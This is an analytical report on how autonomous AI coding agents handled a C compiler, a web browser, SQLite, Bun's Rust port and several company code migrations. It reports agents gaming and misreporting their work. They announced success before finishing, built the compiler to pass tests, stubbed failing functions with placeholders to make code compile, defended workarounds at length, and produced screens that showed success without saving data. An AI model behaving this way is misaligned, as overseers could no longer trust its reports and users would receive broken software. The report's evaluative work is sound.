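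This way of sharing work failed on the Linux kernel until Carlini had GCC compile most of the kernel's files. Using GCC also let the agents narrow down each fault. Suppose the new compiler handles 64 files and compiles one of them incorrectly. If the harness gives half of the suspect files back to GCC and tries again, the result shows which half contains the bad file, so six rounds are enough to find it. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs took a further search.

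The finished compiler could build a version of Linux that starts on three families of processor. It could also build several widely used databases, the video converter FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. But on ordinary PC processors it needed GCC for the code that starts Linux. Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a runnable program, had too many bugs to use in the demonstration. Even with all its optimisations on, it produced slower programs than GCC did with all optimisations off. Carlini doesn't consider it a replacement for a real compiler.

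Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, read through the code and its history for *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He compares the agents' compiler to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, before years of refinement. The agents laid out a basic textbook structure in their first major change. Lattner found the design documents impressive but saw nothing new in the compiler.

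Lattner mainly criticizes several design choices that seem aimed at passing the tests instead of solving the general problem. The compiler therefore probably won't work well on programs unlike those in its test suite, and the bug reports seem to confirm this. Hidden tests, like those in MirrorCode, are meant to catch this kind of weakness.

Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents couldn't go online. But Lattner thinks the code of GCC and LLVM, the system Clang belongs to, was clearly in the model's training data, and that Claude in effect translated large parts of both into Rust. He doesn't object to this, because he learned from GCC while building Clang, but it makes the compiler weaker evidence about software for which the model has seen no close equivalent.

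### Thousands of agents and a web browser

Lin's browser at Cursor began as a personal project in late 2025. Lin had Claude Opus 4.5 write a plan for a browser and then repeatedly told it to keep going. The model lost track of what it was doing and often announced success when it was far from finished. It could write good code in small pieces, though, so Lin tried giving the pieces to many agents.

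At first the agents had equal status and chose their own tasks. Waiting for locks on the shared file slowed them down badly. After the locks were removed, Lin found that the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so work continued for long periods without progress. An agent that picks its own tasks can usually find an easier one, and none of these agents was responsible for the browser as a whole. Carlini's agents also chose their own tasks, but they could see what was left to do from failing tests.

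Lin then divided the work into four roles:

1. A planner decided what to build next and how.
2. An executor took responsibility for completing the plan and gave out tasks.
3. Workers each did one task.
4. A judge decided whether the work was complete or needed another round.

This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change partway through. Lin next tried a single executor that planned continuously, without a separate planner or judge. With so many duties, it paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself and reported that it had finished before the work was done.

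In the final design, a main planner writes no code and can hand parts of the project to other planners. Each worker has its own copy of the code and finishes by sending its planner a note on what it did and any concerns or unexpected findings. The planner uses these notes to decide what to do next. In a later post, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin suggests that this division of work succeeds mainly because it saves context. A planner's context window never fills up with details of the code, and a worker can use all of its own for one narrow task. Lin suspects that this matters more than working in parallel.

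Cursor's agents ran for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview about the browser, reports that about 2,000 agents were active at the peak, with about 300 on each of several large machines. The agents used trillions of tokens, compared with just over 2 billion for the compiler.

Cursor announced the browser on January 14, 2026, with a video but no instructions for building it. Two days later, a developer tried to compile it and got 34 errors. embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, checked the last 100 changes and found none that compiled cleanly. Lin's system was designed to tolerate small errors, and Cursor had published the code without a version that outsiders could run.

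By January 19 the project had build instructions, and Willison got the browser to open. Google's home page looked mostly right, but its buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. Willison's own website was readable, but a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. In the interview a few days later, GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN were slow but usable. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, didn't work yet. One agent had switched it off while others were still building that part.

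Lin told Willison that the browser was never meant for real users, and Fortune (2026) reported that such systems weren't ready for production. The project therefore doesn't meet the acceptance condition, but it was a serious attempt at software that takes human teams far longer than a month.

The developer who couldn't compile Cursor's browser then built another one in three days, steering a single Codex agent. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, the new browser had 20,000 lines of code, while Cursor's had grown to about 1.6 million. It displayed Willison's website with everything in place except one image. Cursor's browser was more ambitious, since its agents were also writing a JavaScript engine. But for displaying a simple page, one engineer guiding one agent for three days achieved about as much as thousands of agents working alone.

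### What the people did

In both projects, people did at least part of all five jobs:

| Job | C compiler | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Carlini, including some of the design | Lin |
| Building the harness | Carlini | Lin, with several redesigns |
| Supplying the tests | Carlini collected public test suites and added new checks | Lin supplied the web's technical standards and reference images |
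| Intervening | Carlini added checks as problems appeared | Nobody during a run, but Lin rewrote the instructions between runs |
| Deciding to stop | Carlini | Lin |

The agents wrote the code, chose most of the tasks and made most of the detailed design decisions. Carlini watched for their mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features started to break old ones, so Carlini added an automatic check to stop changes that damaged working code. By the strict standard these were interventions. The most important intervention was probably the comparison with GCC, since all 16 agents were stuck without it.

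Lin reports that the week-long browser run needed no intervention, and the system offered no way to give the agents new instructions once they had started. But there were several runs, and the instructions changed between them. An early version had a structure that could never have grown into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original specification. The agents spent time on obscure features until the instructions set better priorities, and they neglected speed until Lin asked for it and enforced time limits. They also used other people's code for parts of the page layout that Lin wanted written from scratch. A later set of instructions listed the libraries they weren't allowed to use.

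The agents had help during the project, even if nobody interrupted them during a run. Someone who received the browser at the end would care about the whole project.

*Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, an article from February 2026, says it is dubious to claim that the agents worked autonomously, because much of the real work went into designing the environment around them. Carlini reports spending the most effort on the tests and feedback, which supports this view. For example, long test reports filled up the agents' context windows, so the tests had to print only a few lines and save the details in a file. Each error also had to appear on one line with its cause, so that an agent could find it with a simple search.

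This human work may still have taken few hours. If Carlini had spent two full weeks on it, or 80 hours, that would be 8% of the roughly 1,000 hours a person might need to write the compiler. But the work required an expert who knew how language models fail, and the company would have to find such a person before it could save the other 92% of the hours.

### Whether a harness can be reused

One reply to this objection is that somebody only has to build a good harness once. Carlini's loop is about ten lines long and contains nothing specific to compilers. The task files, progress notes and short test reports would suit most software projects. If an engineer spent three weeks on a harness and then used it for 20 projects, that would average less than a day of work per project.

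Cursor tested this later in 2026 by having its agents build a copy of the database program SQLite. The agents had the 835-page manual but no source code, tests, working copy of SQLite or internet access. Lin scored the results with a public test suite of millions of database queries, which the agents didn't know about. The old harness and a redesigned one each ran for four hours with the same models. Databases built with the old harness answered between 11% and 77% of the queries correctly, and those built with the new one answered between 73% and 85%. All four versions built with the new harness eventually reached 100%.

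The old harness didn't transfer well to SQLite. Lin had said in January that most changes to the browser caused no conflicts because the planners kept the agents' tasks apart. On SQLite, agents running Grok 4.5 in the old harness had more than 70,000 conflicts in under two hours, and Cursor had to pause them. With the new harness, the same model had fewer than a thousand in four hours. Cursor has also used this general design to solve mathematics problems, speed up code that runs on graphics processors and find security flaws, so the improved version may transfer better.

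Even the new harness needed adjusting to the model. Lin had wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but it followed some of the instructions too literally and went into runaway loops. Cursor had no time to rewrite the instructions, so it used an older model. A company that buys a harness will therefore probably depend on the seller to keep it working as new models come out.

Tests are harder to reuse, since those for a C compiler don't help a dental company. Carlini could collect public test suites and use GCC because C is old and very widely used. For its migration, the dental company could buy the harness and might already own most of the rest, but it would still have to work out how to test the waiting-list app.

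The SQLite results also show that line counts are a poor measure of a project's size. Two of the databases that passed every test had 4,645 and 64,305 lines in their main part. At 100 lines an hour, the estimate for the same job would be just over a week of work using the first count and nearly four months using the second. So the million lines in Cursor's browser are weak evidence of how long a person would have needed to build it.

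### What later systems took over

By the middle of 2026, a model could build the harness itself. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes a feature of Claude Code in which Claude writes a short program that starts other agents, divides the work among them and has some of them check the others. This is meant to prevent three common failures. A single agent may deal with 35 of 50 security problems and declare the job done. It also tends to prefer its own work when asked to judge it, and it can lose instructions such as "don't change this file" when the harness summarizes earlier text. Anthropic cites a rewrite of the JavaScript tool Bun as an example but gives no measurements of how much the feature helps. It also advises users to describe the method they want in detail, so people still do some of the design work.

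Cursor's new harness took over much of the coordination. When two agents change the same code, a neutral third agent combines their versions. Agents can report a file that has grown too large, and another agent splits it up. Other agents review finished work, some with the worker's full record and some with only the code, because different reviewers miss different mistakes. The agents also maintain a short guide that every new agent receives when it starts.

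The SQLite agents needed no tests from people either. They had a very detailed manual, and the models had probably learned a lot about such a well-known program during training. This may explain why their results look much better than those on ProgramBench, where agents could run the original program. The test suite checks only whether queries return the right answers, so a database could pass all of it and still lose data in a power cut. People at Cursor still chose the project and reviewed the code and the agents' records for cheating.

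Anthropic gives an unusually complete list of what people supplied in a November 2026 experiment, described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026). In the experiment, 1,000 agents turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a result in number theory, into a form that a computer can check line by line. They had ordinary programming tools and a shared database, and they finished in 28.7 hours with nobody steering them. In September, dozens of agents had done the same task in 11 days, with a researcher's direction and a platform designed for such work.

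People gave the agents 60 statements to prove, along with a one-sentence outline, the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results that were already proved. They also made one agent the leader and the other 999 its helpers. During the run, the harness sent the leader 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to continue. A year earlier, Lin had been manually telling a single agent to keep going.

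The 47 proved results came from the September project, so the new team indirectly benefited from the researcher's earlier guidance. The computer accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so the agents also had a perfect test of correctness, which hardly any software project has. Replacing the researcher was also expensive. The agents produced about 2 billion tokens, which would cost around $80,000 at the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), not counting the text they read.

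Another of Anthropic's demonstrations from November is closer to ordinary software, and people seem to have done even less for it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, the model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system, one of Ngo's examples of a month-long task. The system starts on a laptop and has its own kernel, windows, a login screen and an installer. A person only set the task, according to *Нейросеть за одну неделю без помощи человека создала полноценную рабочую ОС* (2026), a report from the Russian technology news site CNews.

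If that is right, the agents took over nearly everything that Carlini and Lin had done by hand nine or ten months earlier, except setting the goal and accepting the result. But as CNews points out, Anthropic had released neither the system nor its source code, so nobody outside the company could judge its quality. People discovered the failures in Cursor's browser within two days because anyone could download the code and try to compile it.

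## Codebase migrations carried out by agents

Migrations are easier for outsiders to judge than an unreleased operating system, because the software being migrated already has users who notice when something breaks.

Engineers used to avoid large migrations. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) recalls that Joel Spolsky, in a 2000 essay, called Netscape's decision to rewrite its code from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. Rewrites usually run into trouble because the old program keeps changing in the meantime. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a team that expects a rewrite to take nine months. By then the old program has features that the new one lacks, and the team needs about six more months to add them, while the old program gains still more.

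A migration that takes two weeks mostly avoids this problem. Migrations also suit agents because the old program serves as the specification, tests often already exist, and much of the work can be split up by file.

Engineer's Codex warns that agents still miss the old system's hidden behaviour. Suppose the dental company's booking system has always ignored a stray space after a patient's name. Nobody wrote that rule down and no test covers it, but receptionists type stray spaces every day. If the new version treats "Smith" and "Smith " as two patients, it can pass every test and still fail when receptionists start using it.

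### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and also installs packages and runs tests. It has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and builds its coding agent, Claude Code, on it.

Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to free memory themselves. Bun kept having bugs in which its code failed to free memory, freed it twice or used it after freeing it. Rust frees most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that would free memory twice or use it after it has been freed.

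Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to port it by hand. That is roughly 6,000 hours, or 36 working months, which implies a plausible rate of 89 lines an hour. METR bases its estimates on the hours needed by people new to a project, so the job would be longer by its convention.

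Sumner instead set aside a week to try a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The trial became the real port, which took 11 days, from May 3 to May 14, 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model, but Bun's code is public and other companies have tested the result.

Sumner decided at the start that the agents would port everything at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. Sumner also had them keep the structure of the Zig code, so that its maintainers could still find things in the Rust version. Sumner then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's common Zig patterns in Rust, which produced a guide of about 600 lines. Agents also worked out how long each piece of memory had to last, which Rust often requires programmers to state and Zig doesn't.

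The first run covered only 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the code but not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They later caught a bug in code that compiled and looked plausible. The new code passed some memory to a library that would free it shortly afterwards, but Rust freed it immediately.

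When Sumner started the agents on all the files, they began undoing one another's work within about two minutes because they shared one copy of the code. One agent ran a Git command that set aside everyone's unsaved changes, another brought some back, and then one discarded whatever wasn't saved. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk. Sumner instructed the agents not to use Git except to save a specific file, then split them into four groups of 16 and gave each group its own copy.

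At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. They finished translating in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, but none of the code worked yet.

The average file had 370 lines. At 100 lines an hour, a person would need just under four hours to translate one, so the translation mostly consisted of half-day tasks. Making the files work together was harder to divide into small tasks. Sumner wanted to split the code into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster, but many files had circular dependencies. After the agents removed these, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

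All 64 agents worked on those errors. Some took the instruction to get everything compiling too literally and replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders. Others wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and a few hours later both habits had stopped. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that the agents fixed errors from midnight until 11:30 the next morning while Sumner and the team slept.

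The last stage was to pass Bun's existing tests. They were written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, so the agents could use them unchanged on the Rust version. Within two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The whole suite passed on Linux a day and a half later, and Windows was the last platform to pass. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing 1.39 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the code.

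The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. At the dental company's rate of $150 an hour, 6,000 hours of engineers' time would have cost $900,000. The agents read more than 100 tokens for every one they wrote, because each had to study the old code, the guide and other agents' changes.

The agents wrote nearly all of the port, but they didn't do it autonomously. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading what they produced and looking for problems. When something went wrong, Sumner usually had Claude change the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand, so one correction could improve hundreds of files. At ten hours a day, Sumner's work would come to 110 hours, less than 2% of the time a port by hand would have taken. Without this supervision, the agents might have kept discarding one another's work or filling the program with placeholders.

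### Whether Bun's tests were enough

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, points out that the same tests had failed to catch the memory bugs in the Zig version, and asks why anyone should trust them to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed new code. The question is fair, even though Kelley created Zig and has fallen out with Sumner.

Two agents checked each translated file, and Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original. No human read all of it. At 500 lines an hour, reading it all would take one person about 2,000 hours, or a full working year.

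Passing the tests meant that the new version behaved like the old one in the cases the tests covered. Outside those cases, the port could preserve old bugs and introduce new ones. By July 8, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. That is one for every 28,000 lines of the original code, not counting any faults still undiscovered.

Several of the bugs came from code that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust but works differently. One example is the assertion, a line that checks an assumption and stops the program if it is false. In Bun's Zig code, any work inside an assertion always ran. The agents used a Rust version that is removed from the finished product, along with everything inside it. One assertion also registered a file for automatic page reloading, so reloading broke for some developers, although it still worked in the debug build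 that Bun's programmers use.

Another fault was an example of hidden behaviour. When certain texts had an odd number of bytes, a Zig function ignored the last byte, but its Rust replacement crashed.

The agents also left a placeholder value of 64 instead of 2,048 in the code that stores long file names. They added a comment that a later stage would supply the real value, but nobody did. Bun could now hold only about 270,000 such names instead of 8.4 million, too few for some real projects. The tests passed because none of them exceeded the lower limit.

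Rust's compiler separately checks for memory errors, which partly answers Kelley. But in July about 27,000 of the roughly 780,000 lines of Rust were in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers are responsible for some of the checking the compiler normally does. Bun needs many of these blocks because it uses C and C++ libraries.

The team kept looking for faults after the merge. Agents carried out 11 rounds of security review, and an automated program fed unusual inputs to the parts of Bun that read code and data files. The program's first 100 billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed.

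Use in real products gave better evidence. Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on June 17. Sumner says it started 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone otherwise noticed the change. Willison (2026) examined an installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files in it, along with the number of a Bun version that didn't yet have a stable release.

Prisma, a company whose hosting service runs customers' programs on Bun, tested the new version of Bun for two faults it kept encountering. The first appeared when a program read the same file repeatedly. The old version used more than 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 reads and eventually crashed, while the new one peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 reads. The second fault, which left programs waiting forever for a database after a pause, also disappeared. Prisma launched its public beta on the new version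 but cautions that people still need to audit the unsafe code and review the translation.

Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. Kelley replies that people remove bugs mainly by spending time on them, and that some of the improvements, such as the smaller download, came from work the team could have done in Zig. Kelley may well be right about the download size, but Sumner reasonably answers that the team tried to fix one large memory leak in the Zig version and never merged the fix, because it was hard to be confident in it without Rust's automatic clean-up.

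The tests were enough to show that the port was worth keeping, but not enough to release it to everyone. Sumner took the same view and merged the code before he was confident enough to release it. The first stable version, Bun 1.4, came out more than two months later. Bun has since fixed another 202 issues in version 1.4.1, though that total doesn't separate faults in the port from old bugs and problems with new features.

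Some people make nearly the opposite criticism, that the job was easy because the agents could compare their work with a correct program. Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks this understates the result, since people who can build checks for their software can have agents refine it until it works. But building the checks can be a large part of the work, and Sumner started with tests that Bun's developers had written over several years.

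### Replacing a program piece by piece

GitHub used agents for a port of similar size but chose the gradual approach that Sumner had rejected. It moved Copilot's runtime, the part that runs the coding agent's loop and tools, from TypeScript to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, puts the result at 800,000 lines of Rust and thinks a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

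*Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the migration took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that people can review before merging. A bridge between Rust and the old language let old and new parts run in the same program. Engineer's Codex reports that GitHub ported one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the migration, more than one a day.

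This was about nine times slower than the Bun port, but it made faults easier to find. Pull requests averaged about 6,000 lines of Rust, so if a release broke something, engineers could start by checking the component they had just replaced. Sumner's agents, by contrast, had to get more than half a million lines working before they could run Bun at all.

Toub estimates that the port would have taken a whole team a year or two without agents. With agents, it cost about $120,000 in tokens and took three weeks of Toub's time. Other engineers supported the work, so the total human time was probably higher. By late August, GitHub was shipping the Rust runtime in its command-line product, though the part that users see was still in TypeScript (GitHub, 2026).

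*Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a similar migration at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Microsoft moved Copilot Cowork's runtime from Python to Rust while people were using the product.

A company can also run the old and new systems side by side. Each request goes to both, but users get only the old system's answer, and a program records any difference between the two answers. If the dental company did this for a week, it could test the new booking system on the odd things patients and receptionists really do. It would have to stop the new system from sending reminders, or patients would get two.

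The next step is usually a staged release, in which the new system takes over 1% of requests, then perhaps 10%, 50% and finally all of them. Starting small limits how many people an early fault affects, but it also means that rare faults may not show up. Suppose the booking system gets 50,000 requests a day and the new version fails on one in 10,000. At 1%, the chance of seeing a failure in a day is about 5%, while at 100% there would be about five failures a day.

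GitLab (2026), which makes software for managing code, used both methods for the 121 rate limits in an old system that it wanted to replace. Rate limits stop anyone from making too many requests, for example by trying thousands of passwords. A team of three people worked with agents that wrote the specifications, code and tests. The people decided what to change, designed the new system, controlled its release and gave the final review.

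The rollout of the first five limits went from 1% to 50% of requests on May 4, 2026, and to 100% the next day. The old and new systems agreed throughout. One of the engineers, Bob Van Landuyt, suspected that this was only because nobody had exceeded a limit, which would mean the new system's enforcement was still untested, so he set out to generate enough traffic to exceed one.

The second group covered 95 places in the code and ran side by side with the old system for days. When GitLab let the new system start blocking requests, some users who weren't logged in got an error. The new code had to fit three pieces of text into two slots, and one of them overwrote the information that identified the user.

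The comparison had flagged a difference for this limit. But the two systems sometimes gave different results for harmless reasons, and GitLab's dashboard didn't separate these from real faults. The warning was still on the dashboard while the team raised the release to 100%. A review of the specification, an automatic code review and the staged release had also failed to catch the fault. GitLab switched the new system off for those limits and released a fix two days later.

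Ten days after the first release, another engineer, Max Woolf, checked the code against the full list and found limits the project had missed. There were 17, or 14% of the total. GitLab blames this partly on Claude, which overlooked some limits that exist only in the paid edition, and partly on people, because nobody had asked for a running count. Running the old and new systems side by side couldn't have found the missing limits, because the new system had nothing to compare for them.

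Running both systems also put more load on the database that counted requests, which didn't have the capacity for twice the work. GitLab raised the number of connections in steps and stopped at 75,000, because more would have overloaded the processors. By mid-June, all 121 limits were using the new system.

### Person-days and elapsed days

The most widely quoted figure for agents' speed in migrations comes from the business software company Salesforce. One of its teams moved 33 endpoints, the addresses through which other programs use a service, to a new system in 13 days. Salesforce estimates that this would normally take 231 person-days, or seven per endpoint, and calls the migration 18 times faster.

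The estimate of 231 person-days and the 13 days the migration took with agents are in different units. A person-day is one person's work for one day, so 11 people could do 231 person-days of work in 21 days, which is only 1.6 times as long as the migration took with agents. Salesforce doesn't say how many people worked on the migration. If four people worked on it for all 13 days, it took 52 person-days, and the agents reduced the labour by a factor of 4.4. The labour fell by a factor of 18 only if one person did all the work. The headline of The Decoder's *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231-day migration to 13 days* compares the two figures as if both were elapsed days, although the article also gives the estimate in person-days.

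The team wrote rules for converting an endpoint and gave the agents finished examples to copy. The agents then built, tested and repaired the code without human intervention, running several conversions at once. When reviewers criticized a result, the team added the criticism to the rules. The work arrived in five pull requests, the largest containing 21 of the 33 endpoints. At eight hours a day, the estimate of 231 person-days comes to about 11 working months, but most of that seems to be the same week-long job repeated 33 times.

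Salesforce also offers evidence that quality didn't decline, though for the whole company and not this migration. It reports that customer-facing incidents per merged pull request fell by 47% in a year. The Decoder reports a 5% fall in incidents, which is closer to what customers experienced. Both figures can be right, because each developer merged 79% more pull requests than a year earlier. With the same number of developers, a 5% fall in incidents would be a 47% fall per pull request.

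An older Salesforce project took much longer. Patnaik, Mungamuri and Bhandari moved 57,000 tests from one testing tool to another in nine months, compared with an estimated six years by hand. They validated the results with dual runs and handed difficult cases to people. The final pass rate was 99.9%, which would leave about 57 failures.

Spotify has gone furthest in using agents for repetitive changes. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) describes a background agent called Honk that makes the same kinds of change across thousands of repositories. As with the dental company's 500 files, the total can be large even if each task is small. Mitic and Kelly-Fenton also discuss the hard parts, which are checking each change automatically and getting people to handle the resulting pull requests.

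### How autonomous the migrations were

The table leaves out Spotify, whose work is continuous and has no single finish.

| Migration | Size | Elapsed time | Token cost | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, from Zig to Rust | 535,496 lines; about 36 working months by hand | 11 days to merging | $165,000 at list prices | One engineer planned the port, watched the agents and changed their instructions | In Claude Code after a month; stable release after more than two months |
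| GitHub's Copilot runtime, from TypeScript to Rust | Over 800,000 lines of Rust; a team's work for one or two years | 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 | One engineer spent about three weeks on it, with a team in support | In use |
| Salesforce's endpoints | 33 endpoints; 231 person-days by hand | 13 days | Not stated | A team wrote the rules and reviewed the code | Completed |
| Cursor's editor, from Solid to React | 266,000 lines added and 193,000 removed | Over three weeks | Not stated | Engineers built the agent system and still had to review the result | Passed automatic tests; awaiting careful review in January 2026 |
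| GitLab's rate limits | 121 limits | About six weeks from first release to last | Not stated | Three people handled scope, design, release and final review | In use |

Cursor's migration most resembles the dental company's. Solid and React are both frameworks for building what users see on a screen, and the agents replaced one with the other in Cursor's product. Lin describes no human help during the three weeks, although people had put a lot of work into developing the system that ran the agents. The result passed Cursor's automatic tests.

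But Lin also wrote that the migration still needed careful review. It was probably large enough, may have had no interventions, and appeared complete based on its tests, but nobody had accepted it when Lin described it. It therefore met at most three of the four conditions for delivering a month of work. In the migrations that companies did put into use, people had stayed closely involved. They had rewritten the agents' instructions, reviewed each component, or decided how many users should get the new version.

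That pattern doesn't prove the involvement was necessary. Companies have good reasons to supervise anything that millions of people use, and Sumner was using a stronger model than Lin's agents had used a few months earlier. But several interventions fixed problems that would otherwise have ruined or delayed the work, such as the lost changes at Bun and the missing limits at GitLab. Woolf also describes going in circles with an agent and thinking that doing the job alone would have been faster.

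Size is less of a problem, since three of the five projects would have taken at least 11 working months by hand, by the companies' own estimates. Much of the work came in pieces of a few hours or days, and none of the companies measured the longest connected part, so we can't tell from these projects whether any agent had a one-month time horizon. The projects do show that a company can get many months of migration work done with agents whose horizons are much shorter.

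How complete a migration was depended on whether anyone kept a list of what it had to cover. Bun's tests served as its list, and the migration missed only things they didn't cover. GitLab had a list of its rate limits but didn't check the agents' work against it until near the end. An automatically updated count of converted pages would protect the dental company from the same mistake with very little effort.

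All of these accounts come from companies that were pleased enough with a project to publish it, and most of those companies sell AI tools. People have less reason to write about failed migrations, so the cases show that large migrations with agents can succeed, but not how often they do. The Pragmatic Engineer thinks success is more likely than not for a company that has a very good test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code well.

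The costs are also substantial. Bun's port cost about 31 cents in tokens per line of the original, and GitHub's cost about 15 cents per line of the result. At those rates, migrating the dental company's 50,000 lines would cost between $7,500 and $15,400, compared with $25,000 for a month of an engineer's work. With another $300 for reviewing the result, an attempt would pay for itself only if it had at least a 31% chance of success at the lower price or 63% at the higher one. The required chance would be higher still after counting the hours that the company's own engineer would spend preparing the instructions and watching the agents.

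## Building a minimum viable product from a brief

A company builds a minimum viable product to find out whether people want the program, which it already knows when it migrates an existing one. The dental company could get every feature of its waiting-list app working in a month and then discover that patients ignore the text messages. That result would still be useful, because the company would know to stop before spending a year on the app.

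People use "building an MVP" to mean three jobs. The first is cloning an existing product, whose makers have already worked out how it should behave. The second is building what a client describes in a brief and filling in whatever the brief leaves out. The third, and the hardest to test, is deciding what to build: whom the product is for, which problem it solves and what to change once people have tried it. An agent could make a good copy of the scheduling service Calendly without knowing whether dental patients want a waiting list.

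### Cloning a known product

In 2025 Anthropic had a model build a chat application in a run of more than 30 hours, which was unusually long at the time. The length of a run doesn't indicate whether the application delivers messages in the right order or prevents strangers from reading them.

*SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, August 2026) evaluates the finished software instead. Agents had to build 12 business applications modelled on products such as Calendly, the online-shop platform Shopify and Google Docs. The test extends SWE-Marathon, whose other tasks include copying software libraries and speeding up code. The agent starts with an empty folder and a specification that details the requests the application must accept from other programs. It has to work out the internal design itself.

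Half of the score comes from 39 to 187 automated tests per application, which send requests straight to the program. The other half comes from a second agent that opens the application in a browser and tries to complete typical tasks by clicking and typing. The agent building the application sees neither set of tests. Experts also wrote a reference version of each application, which had to pass every test three times, to show that a perfect score is possible.

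Eight models made three attempts at each application. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 74%, GPT-5.5 73%, Grok 4.5 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 65%. The other four scored between 27% and 42%. The test didn't include any of Anthropic's Fable models or GPT-6, which would probably do better.

These are shares of tests passed, so 74% doesn't mean that three quarters of the products worked. Some of the faults would make an application unusable for its main purpose:

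| Application | Fault | Attempts with the fault, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Notion (notes and databases) | Accepted malformed dates or invalid choices | 23 |
| Shopify | Sold the last item to two customers | 22 |
| Calendly | Offered an hour that doesn't exist on the day the clocks go forward | 18 |
| Figma (design) | Let accounts open other accounts' private workspaces | 18 |
| Calendly | Let two people book the same slot | 16 |

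The fault was common among the strongest models too. Even if all 12 Shopify attempts by the four lowest-scoring models had it, so did at least 10 of the 12 attempts by the four highest-scoring models.

Double-booking can happen when two requests for the same slot arrive together and the program checks that the slot is free for both before it saves either booking. A database rule that allows only one booking per slot prevents this, but an agent that tests its application one click at a time will never see the problem. Chauhan and colleagues point out that mature software usually has such rules already, along with correct handling of time zones. An agent migrating the dental company's booking system can copy them from the old code, while an agent that starts from nothing has to know that it needs them.

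Chauhan and colleagues conclude that models reliably build the standard parts of a product, such as login, but struggle with the product's main function. On Calendly, for example, the builds passed 84% of the basic tests and 33% of the scheduling tests. This is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets each application's best group of tests against its worst. For Notion, the automation tool Zapier and the sales software HubSpot, the worst scores were between 0% and 2%. Those applications had identical scores on interface tests, so their core logic may have been better than it looks.

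GPT-5.5's versions of HubSpot passed about 85% of the automatic tests but only 14% of the browser checks, because users had no way to reach many of the functions. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to make the opposite mistake. Some of its screens reported success when the program had saved the wrong data or nothing. A founder would notice a missing button in the first demonstration, but might not notice lost data until customers complained.

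### Building to a client's brief

A student's programming assignment is a simple kind of brief. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 projects, chosen from about 2,800 candidates, from a website that tests computer science students' programs. They include interpreters, management systems and storage software, and people's solutions typically had around ten source files. Each project had a limit of between 2 and 18 submissions. After each submission, the agent learned whether its program had given a wrong answer, crashed or run too slowly.

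Tests made up 80% of the score, and a review of whether the agent had followed the assignment's rules made up the other 20%. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, scored 78 out of 100. The overall acceptance rate was 27%, although here a program decided what to accept.

Most agents did worse when they had to start from nothing. GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71 on the tests when it was given part of the code and 37 when it was given none. But the published averages imply that only five of the 20 projects started from nothing, and all the models date from 2025. Unlike most client briefs, an assignment also has a right answer that a teacher has already worked out.

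*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real, completed commissions, most of them from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. Each consists of a brief, any files the client supplied and the work the freelancer delivered. The agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version.

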